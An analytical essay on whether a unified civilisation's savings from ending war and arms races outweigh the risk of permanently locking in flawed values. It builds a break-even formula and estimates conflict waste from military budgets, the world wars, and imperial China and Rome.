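# Does a Unified Civilisation Save More by Ending War Than It Risks by Fixing the Wrong Values?

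## The two losses and the argument that compares them

A civilisation that spreads from Earth to other stars could end up under one top authority or split into several independent powers. Suppose it splits into five powers, each holding a few thousand star systems. Each keeps weapons because the others do, and each hurries to claim empty systems before a rival gets there. This uses up some of their resources without producing anything that anyone wanted for its own sake. A single authority over all five can stop the arming and the hurrying and put those resources to better uses. But whoever is in charge may be wrong about which uses are better, and with no rivals left, they may stay wrong for as long as there are stars to use.

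A divided civilisation loses something to conflict, and a united one risks a permanent error. Writers on ethics and long-run strategy ask which loss is larger. Much of the modern vocabulary for this question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and later writers on the far future, though Immanuel Kant had already considered a version limited to Earth in 1795.

### Terms

The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use, including any that it never does reach. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi estimate that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. On that estimate, wasting one per cent would mean losing 10²⁰ star systems, so even a small share can be an enormous amount.

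A *unified order* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls this a "singleton" and says that the agency can, in particular, prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic republic covering every inhabited planet would be a unified order, but a government of Earth alone would not be if there were independent space colonies within reach.

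A *divided order* has two or more independent powers and no authority above them, like the sovereign states of Earth today.

*Conflict waste* is the share of usable resources that a divided order spends on arms, deterrence and races for territory, or destroys in war. It includes everything spent on a fleet that one power builds only because its neighbour built one, even if neither fleet ever fires.

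*Lock-in* is harder to define. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, takes its definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Values are locked in when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have held before, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt a value from outside that set. An immortal dictator who designed every later official to share his creed would lock in that creed.

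Lock-in in this sense need not be bad, since the smaller set might contain the right values. Society can also keep changing, because regimes can come and go within the narrower range. MacAskill admits that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and the ordinary influence of early events on later ones, so any estimate of the probability of lock-in depends a little on where one draws the line.

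The last two terms concern what resources are worth. On a *linear* view, twice the resources, equally well used, produce twice the value. For example, someone might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000. On a *diminishing* view, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before, perhaps up to a ceiling. Someone might hold this view because they think a future with a hundred billion free and happy people would already be close to the best possible.

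This difference matters a lot for the comparison. If rival powers waste a tenth of the endowment, a person with linear values will say that a tenth of the value is lost. A person who thinks value has a low ceiling may say that almost none is lost, because nine-tenths of 10²² star systems is still far more than anyone needs.

### What a unified order need not be

Bostrom's category of "one authority" is broad enough to include a world dictatorship, a world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. The machine might only guarantee security and enforce a few background conditions, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

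A singleton might not even have a central office. Bostrom describes a moral code that requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accept the code and can check who complies, outsiders gain by joining, so it spreads until everyone is in. If the code requires enough coordinated action across the whole society, it counts as a singleton. A gradual convergence of all advanced cultures on basically the same goals would also count.

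These cases share the ability to solve coordination problems across the whole civilisation. In an early message to an email list, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the idea does not imply unity of mind and has more to do with global efficiency. He added that the hypothesis does not specify what the efficiency is for. A unified order could pursue any of many goals, including letting people pursue their own goals without coercion.

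Nearly any competent unified order would save resources by ending conflict, whatever its aims, but how much that saving is worth depends on those aims. Sparing ten thousand star systems from an arms race achieves little if the authority then fills them with monuments to its founder.

### Bostrom's two lists

The 2005 paper has a list of advantages and a list of disadvantages, and most later discussion covers similar ground.

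A unified civilisation could avoid arms races, which Bostrom points out are costly even when no war follows and, with future weapons, could end in extinction. It could also avoid a race to colonise space, which, in a model by the economist Robin Hanson, would use up much of what the competitors hoped to gain. Finally, it could redirect evolution by changing which traits lead to success. Where many groups compete freely, the ones that spread fastest come to make up most of the population, whether or not their way of life is worth anything.

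Bostrom also includes extreme inequality. He imagines one state or small elite gaining a decisive technological lead and taking enormous resources for itself. This item is slightly odd because the winner might then form a unified order of its own. His point is that a unified order set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

The main disadvantage of a unified order is that it may turn out bad. A state can turn bad too, but under a single top authority "all the eggs are in one basket," so if that authority turns bad, the whole civilisation does too.

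Bostrom describes the outside corrections that a unified order would lose. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it, and other states may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, and inventions may spread to it from abroad. Reformers can point to a neighbour that is doing better. None of this can happen to a bad authority with nothing outside it. A good authority might keep a variety of societies within it as a precaution, but that depends on its already being good. Bostrom does not estimate how often outside corrections work, and if they usually fail, a unified order gives up little by losing them.

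Some unified orders would also add layers of bureaucracy. Creating one could be expensive and dangerous, especially if one group tried to do it by force while others could still resist. Trying to prevent one could have drawbacks too. Bostrom declined to say whether the benefits of such an order outweigh the burdens of running it, because that depends on its structure, its technology and how bad the coordination problems are. He thought a unified order would more likely than not form eventually, but that doesn't settle whether people should want one.

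The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* gives a shorter list of dangers and ranks them. From least to most grave, they are the loss of diversity and competition, the loss of any chance to emigrate, and global despotism, perhaps totalitarian. It ranks the graver dangers as less likely. Anyone who accepts this ranking has to weigh the low probability of global despotism as well as how terrible it would be.

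Writers who discuss both sets of fears tend not to calculate which loss is larger. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about whether one organisation or many should control advanced AI, is typical. It lists takeover attempts and coordination failures as the dangers of having many powers, and value lock-in, stagnation and a contest for the top position that favours the ruthless as the dangers of having one. It concludes that these are hard to weigh, and that many powers might well be the lesser evil.

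### Kant on universal monarchy

Kant considered the same choice for states rather than star systems. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay on how peace could last, he grants that independent neighbouring states are in a condition of war unless a federation prevents the fighting. He still thinks this condition is rationally preferable to merging the states under one superior power.

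Kant's reason is administrative. Laws lose force as a government gains territory, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that stifles "the seeds of the good" and then falls into anarchy. Kant says every ruler would like to secure peace by ruling the whole world, but differences of language and religion keep peoples apart and also supply pretexts for war. In the long run, he expects growing civilisation to lead to a peace that rests on an equilibrium between lively competitors, unlike the peace that despotism makes in the "burial ground of freedom".

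The preference for rivalry over unity is at least two centuries old, and Kant held it while acknowledging that rivalry leads to wars. He expected unity to lead to a despotism that would do lasting harm before it collapsed. The collapse would at least give people another chance. Bostrom worries that there may be no collapse. He suggests that a unified order "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge.

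It is unclear whether Kant's mechanism would operate in space. Distance should strengthen his case, since a command sent across the Milky Way at the speed of light would take about 100,000 years to arrive. But he was thinking of human officials who grow slack far from the capital, whereas MacAskill's main route to lock-in relies on machines that would follow the same instructions everywhere. If Kant is right about decay, a bad unified regime would last a long time but eventually end. Otherwise, it would be the worst outcome on either of Bostrom's lists short of extinction, and possibly worse than extinction.

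### The argument in four steps

One could reply to all this that the two losses are simply of different sizes. War and deterrence use up part of the endowment, while bad values spoil the whole of it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Conflict between rival powers wastes only a modest share of the cosmic endowment.
2. A lock-in of flawed values loses nearly all the value that the endowment could have produced.
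3. Unification makes such a lock-in appreciably likelier.
4. Therefore the risk of lock-in outweighs what unification would save by ending conflict.

This is a reconstruction. Its parts come from different people, who were mostly arguing about something else.

The claim that unification makes lock-in more likely has the most support. Bostrom's point about missing corrections supports it, as does the Cato Institute's remark about emigration. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill says directly that institutions covering the whole world could be more persistent because they lack outside competition or pressure. But he adds that if territory is much easier to hold than to take, a condition known as *defence-dominance*, each power in a divided order can keep its territory and its values indefinitely. Lock-in could therefore happen under either order, and the argument depends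 on a sizeable difference between the two probabilities.

The hypothesis that MacAskill and Assadi call "Extremity of the Best" is the closest to the claim that flawed values lose nearly everything. Under this hypothesis, the most efficient use of resources produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. If that is true, an authority with slightly wrong goals might achieve almost nothing compared with what was possible. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi recommend agnosticism about the hypothesis. They also note that a future under a permanent dictator could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted.

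MacAskill's own estimates suggest large losses. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, he reports that he once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under one per cent of what it could be, and now puts it at between five and ten per cent. These estimates support the argument less than they seem to, because they average over every future in which civilisation survives, including divided ones. If the average future falls 90 per cent short, a divided order probably falls well short too, and only the extra loss it brings should count against a unified order.

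None of these authors argues for the claim that conflict wastes only a modest share, and Bostrom's use of Hanson's model suggests that he would reject it. The best available support is indirect. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that a group could defend a star system even against a much richer attacker, because the distances are vast, a target light-years away is hard to hit, and the defender could put clouds of dust in the way or threaten to destroy the prize. If so, wars of conquest would rarely be worth fighting.

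But that is defence-dominance again, which also lets a divided order freeze its values in place. The more one relies on it to limit the losses from conflict, the harder it is to argue that only unification makes values permanent. Defence-dominance also doesn't stop the scramble for first possession, and may make it worse, because whoever reaches a system first keeps it for good.

The closest anyone comes to the conclusion is a thought experiment by MacAskill and Assadi called "Strong World Government". In it, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a one per cent risk of human extinction this century. A world government would remove that risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, lowering the value of civilisation by five per cent at all future times. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, staying divided has an expected value of 0.99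 and uniting has a value of 0.95, so uniting is worse.

The example resembles the four-step argument in that a permanent loss of value outweighs a real gain. But the gain in the example is a lower risk of extinction, while the argument's is a saving on arms and races. The example's loss is also small and certain, while the argument's is nearly total but only possible. MacAskill and Assadi invented the figures to attack "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. If the permanent loss were half a per cent instead of five, the same world government would be worth 0.995 and would be the better choice.

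## A formula for when unification is worth the risk

The world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* came out worse than continued division because of the figures MacAskill and Assadi gave it. A short formula shows which figures matter and how large each has to be for unification to be worth the risk.

Let 1 be the value of a future in which civilisation uses the whole cosmic endowment well. Assume for now that value is linear and that civilisation survives whether or not it unifies.

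A divided order loses a share *w* of its resources to conflict and keeps 1 − *w*. If it spends three per cent on arms, races and wars, it keeps 0.97 of its resources.

A unified order avoids that loss but has others. The *cost of unity*, *k*, is the share of resources that the order spends on internal enforcement and bureaucracy, or that people lose in the struggle to set it up. Bostrom listed both kinds of loss but did not estimate either. The order keeps the remaining 1 − *k*.

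A unified civilisation may lock in flawed values. The extra probability of this, compared with a divided order, is *p*, and the *severity*, *L*, is the share of achievable value lost as a result. The civilisation keeps 1 − *L* of the value if this happens and all of it otherwise, so on average it keeps *p*(1 − *L*) + (1 − *p*) = 1 − *pL*.

Unification therefore has the higher expected value when

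(1 − *k*)(1 − *pL*) > 1 − *w*

If unity has no downside apart from the risk of lock-in, *k* is zero and the condition becomes *pL* < *w*. The expected loss from lock-in must be smaller than the saving from peace. Dividing by *L* gives the *break-even probability*, *w*/*L*, at which the expected loss equals the saving.

| Conflict waste (*w*) | Severity (*L*) | Break-even probability (*w*/*L*) |
|---|---|---|
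| 3% | 0.99 | about 3% |
| 30% | 0.99 | about 30% |
| 3% | 0.1 | 30% |
| 3% | 2 | 1.5% |

If locking in flawed values would lose nearly all of the future's value, the break-even probability is almost the same as the share of value that conflict would waste. Someone who expects rivals to waste three per cent should accept unification only if it adds less than about three percentage points to the chance of lock-in. If the likely flaws would lose only a tenth of the value, the same person can tolerate thirty points. A severity of 2, meaning a future as bad as a good one would have been good, halves the tolerable probability from three points to one and a half.

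The size of the cosmic endowment doesn't appear in the formula. With linear value, an endowment a thousand times larger makes both losses a thousand times larger, so the break-even probability doesn't change.

The share *k* needed to run a unified order matters most when conflict wastes little. With *k* included, the condition becomes *pL* < (*w* − *k*)/(1 − *k*). If rivals waste three per cent and running a unified order takes two per cent, the tolerable *pL* falls from three per cent to about one. If running it takes three per cent, unity saves nothing to set against the risk. When rivals waste thirty per cent, the same two per cent hardly matters, since the tolerable *pL* falls only from thirty per cent to about 28.6.

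Both *w* and *k* are averages over the whole future, so brief losses change them little. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots the value of civilisation over time and treats the area under the curve as the total. Suppose the future lasts a million years, with the same resources in each century. A war of unification that destroyed half of one century's resources, and did no lasting damage, would add 0.005 per cent to *k*. A rivalry that wasted thirty per cent of resources for ten thousand years and then ended by itself would put *w* at 0.3 per cent.

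Ord also counts an improvement as permanent only if it would never have happened otherwise. If the rivals would eventually have made peace anyway, unification prevents only the waste before that peace. Resources destroyed in a race for territory are different, because a later peace wouldn't bring them back.

Government agencies use the same kind of calculation. American agencies generally have to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and when they lack the information to quantify a benefit, they often ask how high it would have to be to do so, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) explains in *Nonquantifiable*. This works best when they can put upper or lower bounds on the unknown quantity, or can use a number from a similar case. Without either, Sunstein warns, the exercise may not be "a great deal more than a hunch", though it still shows what information is missing. Military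 budgets at least offer a comparison for *w*, but nobody has ever watched a civilisation fix its values for good, so *p* is the number most likely to be a hunch.

### Severity and expected loss

In the four-step argument, a near-total loss matters more than a modest one because it is more severe. But the decision depends on expected loss, which is severity multiplied by probability. If a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, few owners should pay three per cent of its value each year to insure it.

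With *w* at three per cent and *L* at 0.99, the answer still depends on *p*. If *p* is one per cent, the expected loss from lock-in is about a third of what conflict wastes. If *p* is ten per cent, it is more than three times as large. The argument's third step is only that unification makes lock-in "appreciably" more likely, and the conclusion follows only if "appreciably" means by more than *w*/*L*.

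The economist Bryan Caplan is one of the few people to have put numbers on the risk, in his chapter on totalitarianism for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He writes that when someone calls two risks "serious", it is unclear which they think is greater until they give each a probability. Caplan gives a five per cent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if that number falls to one.

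The difference between those conditional figures, 24.9 percentage points, is one possible value for *p*. If *L* is 0.99, unification is worth the risk only if rivals would otherwise waste more than about a quarter of everything. Caplan adds that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would put *L* above 1. If *L* were 2, rivals would have to waste more than about half.

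The figure of 24.9 points may be too high. A regime that lasts a thousand years and then collapses may do very little damage on a cosmic scale, so only the permanent cases belong in *p*. Caplan's 25 per cent also presumably covers worlds in which a totalitarian state conquered every other country. A union that democracies formed by treaty might add much less risk. On the other hand, his figures leave out every flawed lock-in that isn't totalitarian, such as a contented world republic that is permanently wrong about what matters.

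The careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks the danger is smaller. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, it puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism "much lower" than five per cent, because it thinks most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. It cites the five per cent as Caplan's estimate for perpetual regimes, but he was estimating regimes that last a thousand years or more, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. It expects some increases in global cooperation to be worth the risk, but says it isn't sure how to weigh cooperation against that risk.

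It is also easy to overstate *p*, which should include only the risk of lock-in that unification adds. Rival powers with defensible territory can freeze their values too. If the chance of a flawed lock-in is 50 per cent under a divided order and 51 per cent under a unified one, *p* is one percentage point. Anyone who uses 51 per cent instead will reject unification at once.

A high background risk also makes peace less valuable. If half of all divided futures would waste their resources on flawed values anyway, the resources saved from war will do little good half the time. If *q* is the probability of lock-in under a divided order, and we leave out the cost of unity, unification breaks even when it raises that probability by *w*(1 − *qL*)/*L*. With *w* at three per cent, *L* at 0.99 and *q* at 50 per cent, the break-even increase is about 1.5 percentage points instead of three. One extra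 point of risk would still be acceptable in this example, but two would be too many.

### Adding survival

Either order could also end in extinction. Let *d* be the probability that civilisation survives under a divided order and *u* the probability that it survives under a unified one. Unification is then better when

*u*(1 − *k*)(1 − *pL*) > *d*(1 − *w*)

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) similarly multiplies the chance of survival by the expected value of the future given survival. Raising either factor by a given percentage raises the total by the same percentage. In Ord's example, raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.0125. Making every future moment 1.25 per cent better would do just as much good.

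A percentage point of extinction risk therefore counts about as much as a percentage point of conflict waste. If rivals waste three per cent, and staying divided also carries a one per cent risk of extinction that unity would remove, the tolerable *pL* rises from three per cent to about four. If the extinction risk is ten per cent, it rises to nearly thirteen.

Researchers disagree about whether unity improves the odds of survival. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues from theories of international relations that humanity, if it avoids extinction, is likely to come under a world system of governance, which would significantly reduce extinction risk. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that empowering a global government, which Bostrom proposed as a defence against dangerous technologies, would probably increase existential risk overall. If unity lowered the chance of survival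 from 99 to 98 per cent, the tolerable *pL* would fall from three per cent to two.

These works measure slightly different things. Existential risk includes permanent ruin as well as extinction, and an online essay called *Singleton* counts a stable, tyrannical world government as an existential risk. Anyone who takes *u* from an estimate of existential risk and then multiplies by 1 − *pL* therefore counts the tyranny twice. Forethought uses another definition, treating a future as a failure to survive if its value is almost certain to end up within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. On that definition, a lock-in with severity 0.9999 would count as a failure to survive, but one with severity 0.99 would not. To avoid double counting, *d* and *u* in the condition above have to cover extinction alone.

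In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quoted his own warning to people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity: "unification itself is the greater threat". By his figures, unity is worth the risk only against a danger with at least about a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone, if lasting totalitarianism is exactly as bad as extinction and conflict wastes nothing. In the same post, he said that of the catastrophes in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause.

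### The Strong World Government case

The thought experiment from *Beyond Existential Risk* fits this formula. The bioweapons put *d* at 0.99, the world government raises *u* to 1, and the certain five per cent loss makes *pL* 0.05. With no conflict waste and no other loss from uniting, the result is the same as before: 0.95 for uniting and 0.99 for staying divided.

*Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of any such decision into an *existential impact*, from changing the probability of catastrophe, and a *trajectory impact*, from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, describes the choice as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

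The verdict in favour of division depends on leaving out the waste caused by conflict. If the separate nations waste a share *w* of their resources for as long as they stay separate, division is worth 0.99(1 − *w*). This falls below the authoritarian government's value of 0.95 once *w* passes about four per cent. With waste of five per cent, division would be worth about 0.94, so the authoritarian government would be the better choice. If running that government used up another two per cent of resources, the threshold would rise to about six per cent.

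One reader, replying to *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum, found it plausible that most harmful lock-ins would leave less than a tenth of the value that civilisation could otherwise have had. If so, a small chance of losing more than 90 per cent represents the danger better than a certain loss of five per cent. A 5.6 per cent chance of losing 90 per cent has the same expected loss as the certain five per cent. A world government whose only benefit was removing a one per cent risk of extinction would be worth having only if its chance of causing such a lock-in were below about 1.1 per cent.

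### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying the average *p* by the average *L* gives the right expected loss only if the two are uncorrelated. They may well rise together, because a government ruthless enough to crush all opposition is more likely both to make its values permanent and to have terrible ones. Suppose half of possible unified orders have a *p* of two per cent and an *L* of 0.2, and the other half have a *p* of ten per cent and an *L* of 1. The averages are six per cent and 0.6, which multiply to 3.6 per cent, but the true expected loss is 5.2 per cent. If conflict wasted 4.5 per cent, someone using the averages would wrongly choose to unify.

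The chance of survival and the value of the future can also be correlated. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a two per cent risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19 per cent of the best feasible value, while a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and would achieve one per cent. The simple average of the two achievements is ten per cent. But people who learn that they have just averted a catastrophe should be 95 per cent sure that they live in the badly run world, so the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9 per cent of the best feasible value. A unified order that mainly prevented extinction in badly run worlds would therefore do less good than *d* and *u* suggest.

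When each extra resource adds less value, wasting a share of the resources loses a smaller share of the value. If four times the resources give only twice the value, wasting three per cent of them loses about 1.5 per cent of the value, and if value has a low ceiling, the loss is close to nothing. Severity need not shrink in the same way, and may even grow, because flawed values spoil the use of the resources however many there are. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that badness has no lower limit even if goodness has a ceiling, in which case a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as a utopia is good. Even a tiny extra chance of such a universe would outweigh any saving from peace. However, a low ceiling could also make lock-in fairly harmless, if the regime left a small part of the endowment to people with better values and did nothing terrible with the rest.

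Risk aversion also usually counts against unification. The formula treats a certain loss of three per cent as equal to a three per cent chance of losing everything, but many people would much prefer the certain loss. If *w* is a certain three per cent and *L* is 0.99, the break-even probability falls from three per cent to about 1.7 per cent for someone who ranks gambles by the average square root of their value. This assumes that conflict waste is steady. If the three per cent is an average over long quiet periods and a small chance of a ruinous war, a cautious person has reason to fear division as well.

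The formula doesn't include how a unified order came to power, so one that began with a treaty gets the same score as one that began with a conquest if their *k*, *p*, *L* and chance of survival are the same. Ord says that his method has this limitation because it measures only value and leaves out any part of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Someone who thinks that no faction may subject everyone else without their consent will reject a conquest even if it passes the test easily. The destruction a conquest causes is included in *k*, but even the loss of every city on Earth would be a negligible share of 10²² star systems.

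## What war and arms have cost on Earth

Conflict waste can be estimated from published military budgets and historians' counts of the dead. World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). That was 2.5 per cent of the world's gross domestic product (GDP), the highest share since 2009. China spent 1.7 per cent of its GDP, the United States 3.1 per cent, Russia 7.5 per cent, and Ukraine, which is fighting off an invasion, 40 per cent.

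SIPRI's figures for military spending include soldiers' pay and pensions, weapons, military research and military activity in space. They leave out policing, veterans' benefits and the damage the weapons do.

### Arms compared with war

In *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, the political scientists Coe and Dalton estimate that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war between 1960 and 2008, because wars are rare while nearly every state pays for an army every year.

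Coe and Dalton measure the cost of arming by military spending. This is probably too low, since a conscript often costs the economy more than his pay. The cost of war is harder to estimate, because for most wars the only available figure is the number of battle deaths. They value each death at 150 times GDP per head in the victim's country. Economists get roughly this ratio from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

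They then multiply the result to cover everything else, such as civilian deaths, injuries, ruined buildings and lost trade. The multipliers come from studies of the full cost of particular wars. Coe and Dalton know of only four such estimates, and in their draft they had worked out the multiplier for only two: about 10 for Iraq in its war with Iran, and about 34 for the United States in Iraq.

For all the other wars, they assume that the multiplier rises with a country's income, either in a straight line or in a single step. In the step version, they deliberately exaggerate the cost of war by applying the Iraqi multiplier to every country no richer than Iraq and the American multiplier to every richer country. They also try counting some wartime military spending as a cost of war instead of a cost of arming, moving all of it for a state fighting for its existence and up to 40 per cent for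 a state in a limited war.

| Method | Cost of arming ÷ cost of war, all military spending counted as arming | The same, with the most wartime spending moved to war |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.95–3.49 | 1.91–2.18 |
| Step | 1.94–2.24 | 1.09–1.23 |

The "at least three times" figure holds only when the straight-line method is used and no spending is moved. Arming still costs more in every case, though only slightly in the last.

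The multipliers could also be wrong. Coe and Dalton say that both multipliers would have to be too low by a factor of 2.5 under the straight-line method, or 4 under the step method, to reverse their finding. This doesn't fit their own ratios. Doubling every multiplier doubles the cost of war, so under the step method it would be enough for the multipliers to be too low by a factor of about two.

The comparison also depends on the value placed on a life. Valuing each death at 300 times GDP per head, with the same multipliers, would have made war about as costly as arming under the step method. In practice the multipliers would fall, because each one is a war's total cost divided by the value of its battle deaths, and those deaths made up only about a tenth of the estimated cost to Iraq. A bigger problem is that the method values a life in a poor country at a small fraction of a life in a rich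 one, and most of the wars involved poor countries. Counting every life equally would raise the estimated cost of war.

Conflict waste is the sum of the costs of war and arming. Arming costs 2.5 per cent today, so if war costs a third as much, the total is about 3.3 per cent. On the assumptions least favourable to Coe and Dalton, it is a little under five per cent.

These totals apply a ratio from 1960–2008 to a more violent period. Conflicts killed fewer than 29,000 people in 2008 and more than 181,000 in the latest year, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Report* (2026). On the other hand, Coe and Dalton include civil wars, which a single authority might not end.

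### The world wars

Both world wars fall outside Coe and Dalton's period. Blomberg and Hess's *A Scorecard for Humanity* covers the whole twentieth century and puts military spending at an average of about five per cent of world GDP a year. It puts the cost of the First World War at about 20 per cent of world GDP and that of the Second at almost 40 per cent.

Those last two figures measure military spending and leave out other damage, such as deaths and bombed cities. In *Armed Conflicts* (2011), the working paper behind that summary, Blomberg and Hess plot this spending year by year, and almost 40 per cent is the peak during the Second World War. The size of the peak depends on how countries are weighted. In 1944 the average country devoted 11 per cent of its combined military spending and private consumption to the military, but the figure is 33 per cent if larger economies count for more.

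The five per cent average already includes the two peaks, so adding them would count them twice. They account for much of the average. If spending had stayed at its peak throughout both wars, those ten years would have contributed 3.2 of the five percentage points.

Blomberg and Hess also calculate that people in the average country would permanently give up eight per cent of their private consumption to avoid returning to the military spending of 1944. The figure is 26 per cent when larger economies count for more, and about 39 per cent when battle deaths are also included. This last step is doubtful because it treats the share of the world's people who died in battle over the whole war, about one per cent, as the risk of death in every year. All these figures assume a Second World War that never ends, so they are closer to a ceiling on conflict waste than an estimate of it.

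A better way to include the deaths is to spread their cost over the whole century. The two world wars killed between 78 and 90 million people, when the world's population was about 2.5 billion or less. Coe and Dalton value each death at 150 years of average income, so these deaths cost about five years of world GDP, or five per cent a year over the century. That equals the century's military spending, even without counting destroyed property. Coe and Dalton's finding therefore seems right for 1960 to 2008 but probably wrong for the twentieth century as a whole, at least on their valuation of life.

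That valuation measures what people would pay to stay alive, which is much more than they would have produced. Blomberg and Hess estimate that a soldier killed in the Second World War lost about 39 years of life. If each death in the world wars is valued at 39 years of average income, the loss falls to about 1.3 per cent a year. Conflict waste in the twentieth century then comes to between six and ten per cent, excluding physical destruction and deaths in other wars.

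Risk-averse people might pay more than this to end war. Blomberg and Hess cite the economist Robert Barro, who estimated that society would give up around 20 per cent of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters, including major wars. His estimate includes the value of removing uncertainty as well as the average loss, so it should be used in the risk-averse version of the formula.

### What a single authority would still pay for

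Some published figures are much larger. The Institute for Economics & Peace puts the economic impact of violence in 2025 at $21.8 trillion, or 10.5 per cent of world GDP, after adjusting for price differences between countries. Military spending makes up $9.5 trillion of this, but governments spent only half of that. The Institute adds a second dollar for each dollar spent, to represent the benefits the money could have brought elsewhere.

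The total also covers police, courts, prisons, private guards, violent crime, fear of violence and suicide. These make up nearly half of it, and people would still commit murders and need police under a world government. Without these items and the second dollar, the total is about 2.8 per cent of GDP, which covers military spending, veterans' care, refugees, conflict deaths and economic losses from conflict.

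The figure can be much higher in a year when a large war begins. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) puts the first-year loss from the war in Ukraine at 1.5 per cent of world GDP on its website. It estimates a loss of 0.6 per cent from the war in Iran that began in 2026, if an extended ceasefire or stalemate holds.

A world authority would not save all of this, because it would have to keep its own territory together. Governments already spend about 1.5 per cent of world GDP directly on internal security, compared with 2.3 per cent on their militaries by the same accounting. Divided states need police too, so only spending above that 1.5 per cent would be a cost of unity. An authority that abolished national armies might need more police, or an internal army, to deal with rebels. If it had to raise internal security spending by half, *k* would be about 0.8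 per cent, and a saving of 3.3 per cent would shrink to 2.5. If it had to double that spending, the saving would be 1.8 per cent.

Some wars would also continue. Ukraine accounted for about 84,000 of the latest year's conflict deaths, and a world government able to prevent invasions would presumably have prevented most of them. But Sudan's civil war, with more than 16,000 confirmed deaths in the past year, is being fought within a single state, as any war under a world government would be.

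Imperial China shows how unity can save money in most years and lose a great deal in a few. According to *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018), the Chinese state collected 11.8 grams of silver per person in taxes in 1750, while European states collected 58 on average. These taxes equalled six per cent of the cost of bare subsistence in China and 27 per cent in Europe. Ko and colleagues argue that centralisation spared China wasteful competition between states. But not all of the gap is waste from conflict, since taxes also pay for useful things and a state may collect little because it is weak.

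China's wars were rarer than Europe's but often far deadlier. Ko and colleagues count five wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people in China, and two in Europe. China's population fell by about 30 million, or a third, between 1223 and 1292, the period of the Mongol invasions. Europe had many armies in different places, so one defeat was less likely to bring down the whole continent. These death tolls are very uncertain, but the difference between the two regions is large.

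Collapses like this can cancel the savings from peace. If a collapse cuts output by a third and recovery takes 150 years at a steady pace, the total loss is 25 years of normal output. One such collapse every 500 years would add five percentage points to *k*, the same share of output that the world spent on its militaries in the twentieth century.

A unified civilisation would have no outside enemies, but if it kept an army, it would still have to guard against its own generals. China's worst wars usually involved nomads from the northern grasslands, but An Lushan, whose rebellion was among the deadliest of these wars, was a general serving the empire he nearly destroyed.

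The Roman Empire was also cheap to run. *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income in the Roman Empire* (Scheidel and Friesen, 2009) estimates that its roughly 70 million people earned close to 20 billion sesterces a year in the mid-second century. The imperial budget was about 900 million and city taxes were perhaps another 100 million, together about five per cent of that income. This paid for the whole government, including the armies on the frontiers. Twentieth-century states spent about the same share on their militaries alone. Scheidel and Friesen call their reconstruction "controlled conjecture", and the Roman share could have been nearly eight per cent if wheat was cheaper than they suppose.

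On this evidence, a world authority that did not itself collapse might save two or three per cent of output in decades like recent ones, and perhaps close to ten per cent over a century with two world wars. If locking in flawed values would lose nearly everything, even the larger saving would justify only about ten percentage points of added lock-in risk. Caplan's conditional estimates implied an increase of nearly 25 points.

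### From Earth to other stars

These percentages come from about a century of records on one planet, and several things could make them misleading for a civilisation spread across many star systems.

Military spending seems to depend less on the number of rivals than on how neighbours behave. The number of countries rose from 57 in 1900 to 192 in 2000, yet military spending fell from about seven per cent of world GDP at the peak of the Korean War to 3.5 per cent in 1980, and further after that. Research that Blomberg and Hess cite found that when one country cuts its military spending, its neighbours typically follow. Military spending could therefore be higher with five powers that watch each other closely than with fifty that don't.

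Distance could reduce the waste. The states in these records could usually reach their enemies within weeks, while a fleet travelling between stars would need years. If defence had the advantage over attack, each power might get by with a small force.

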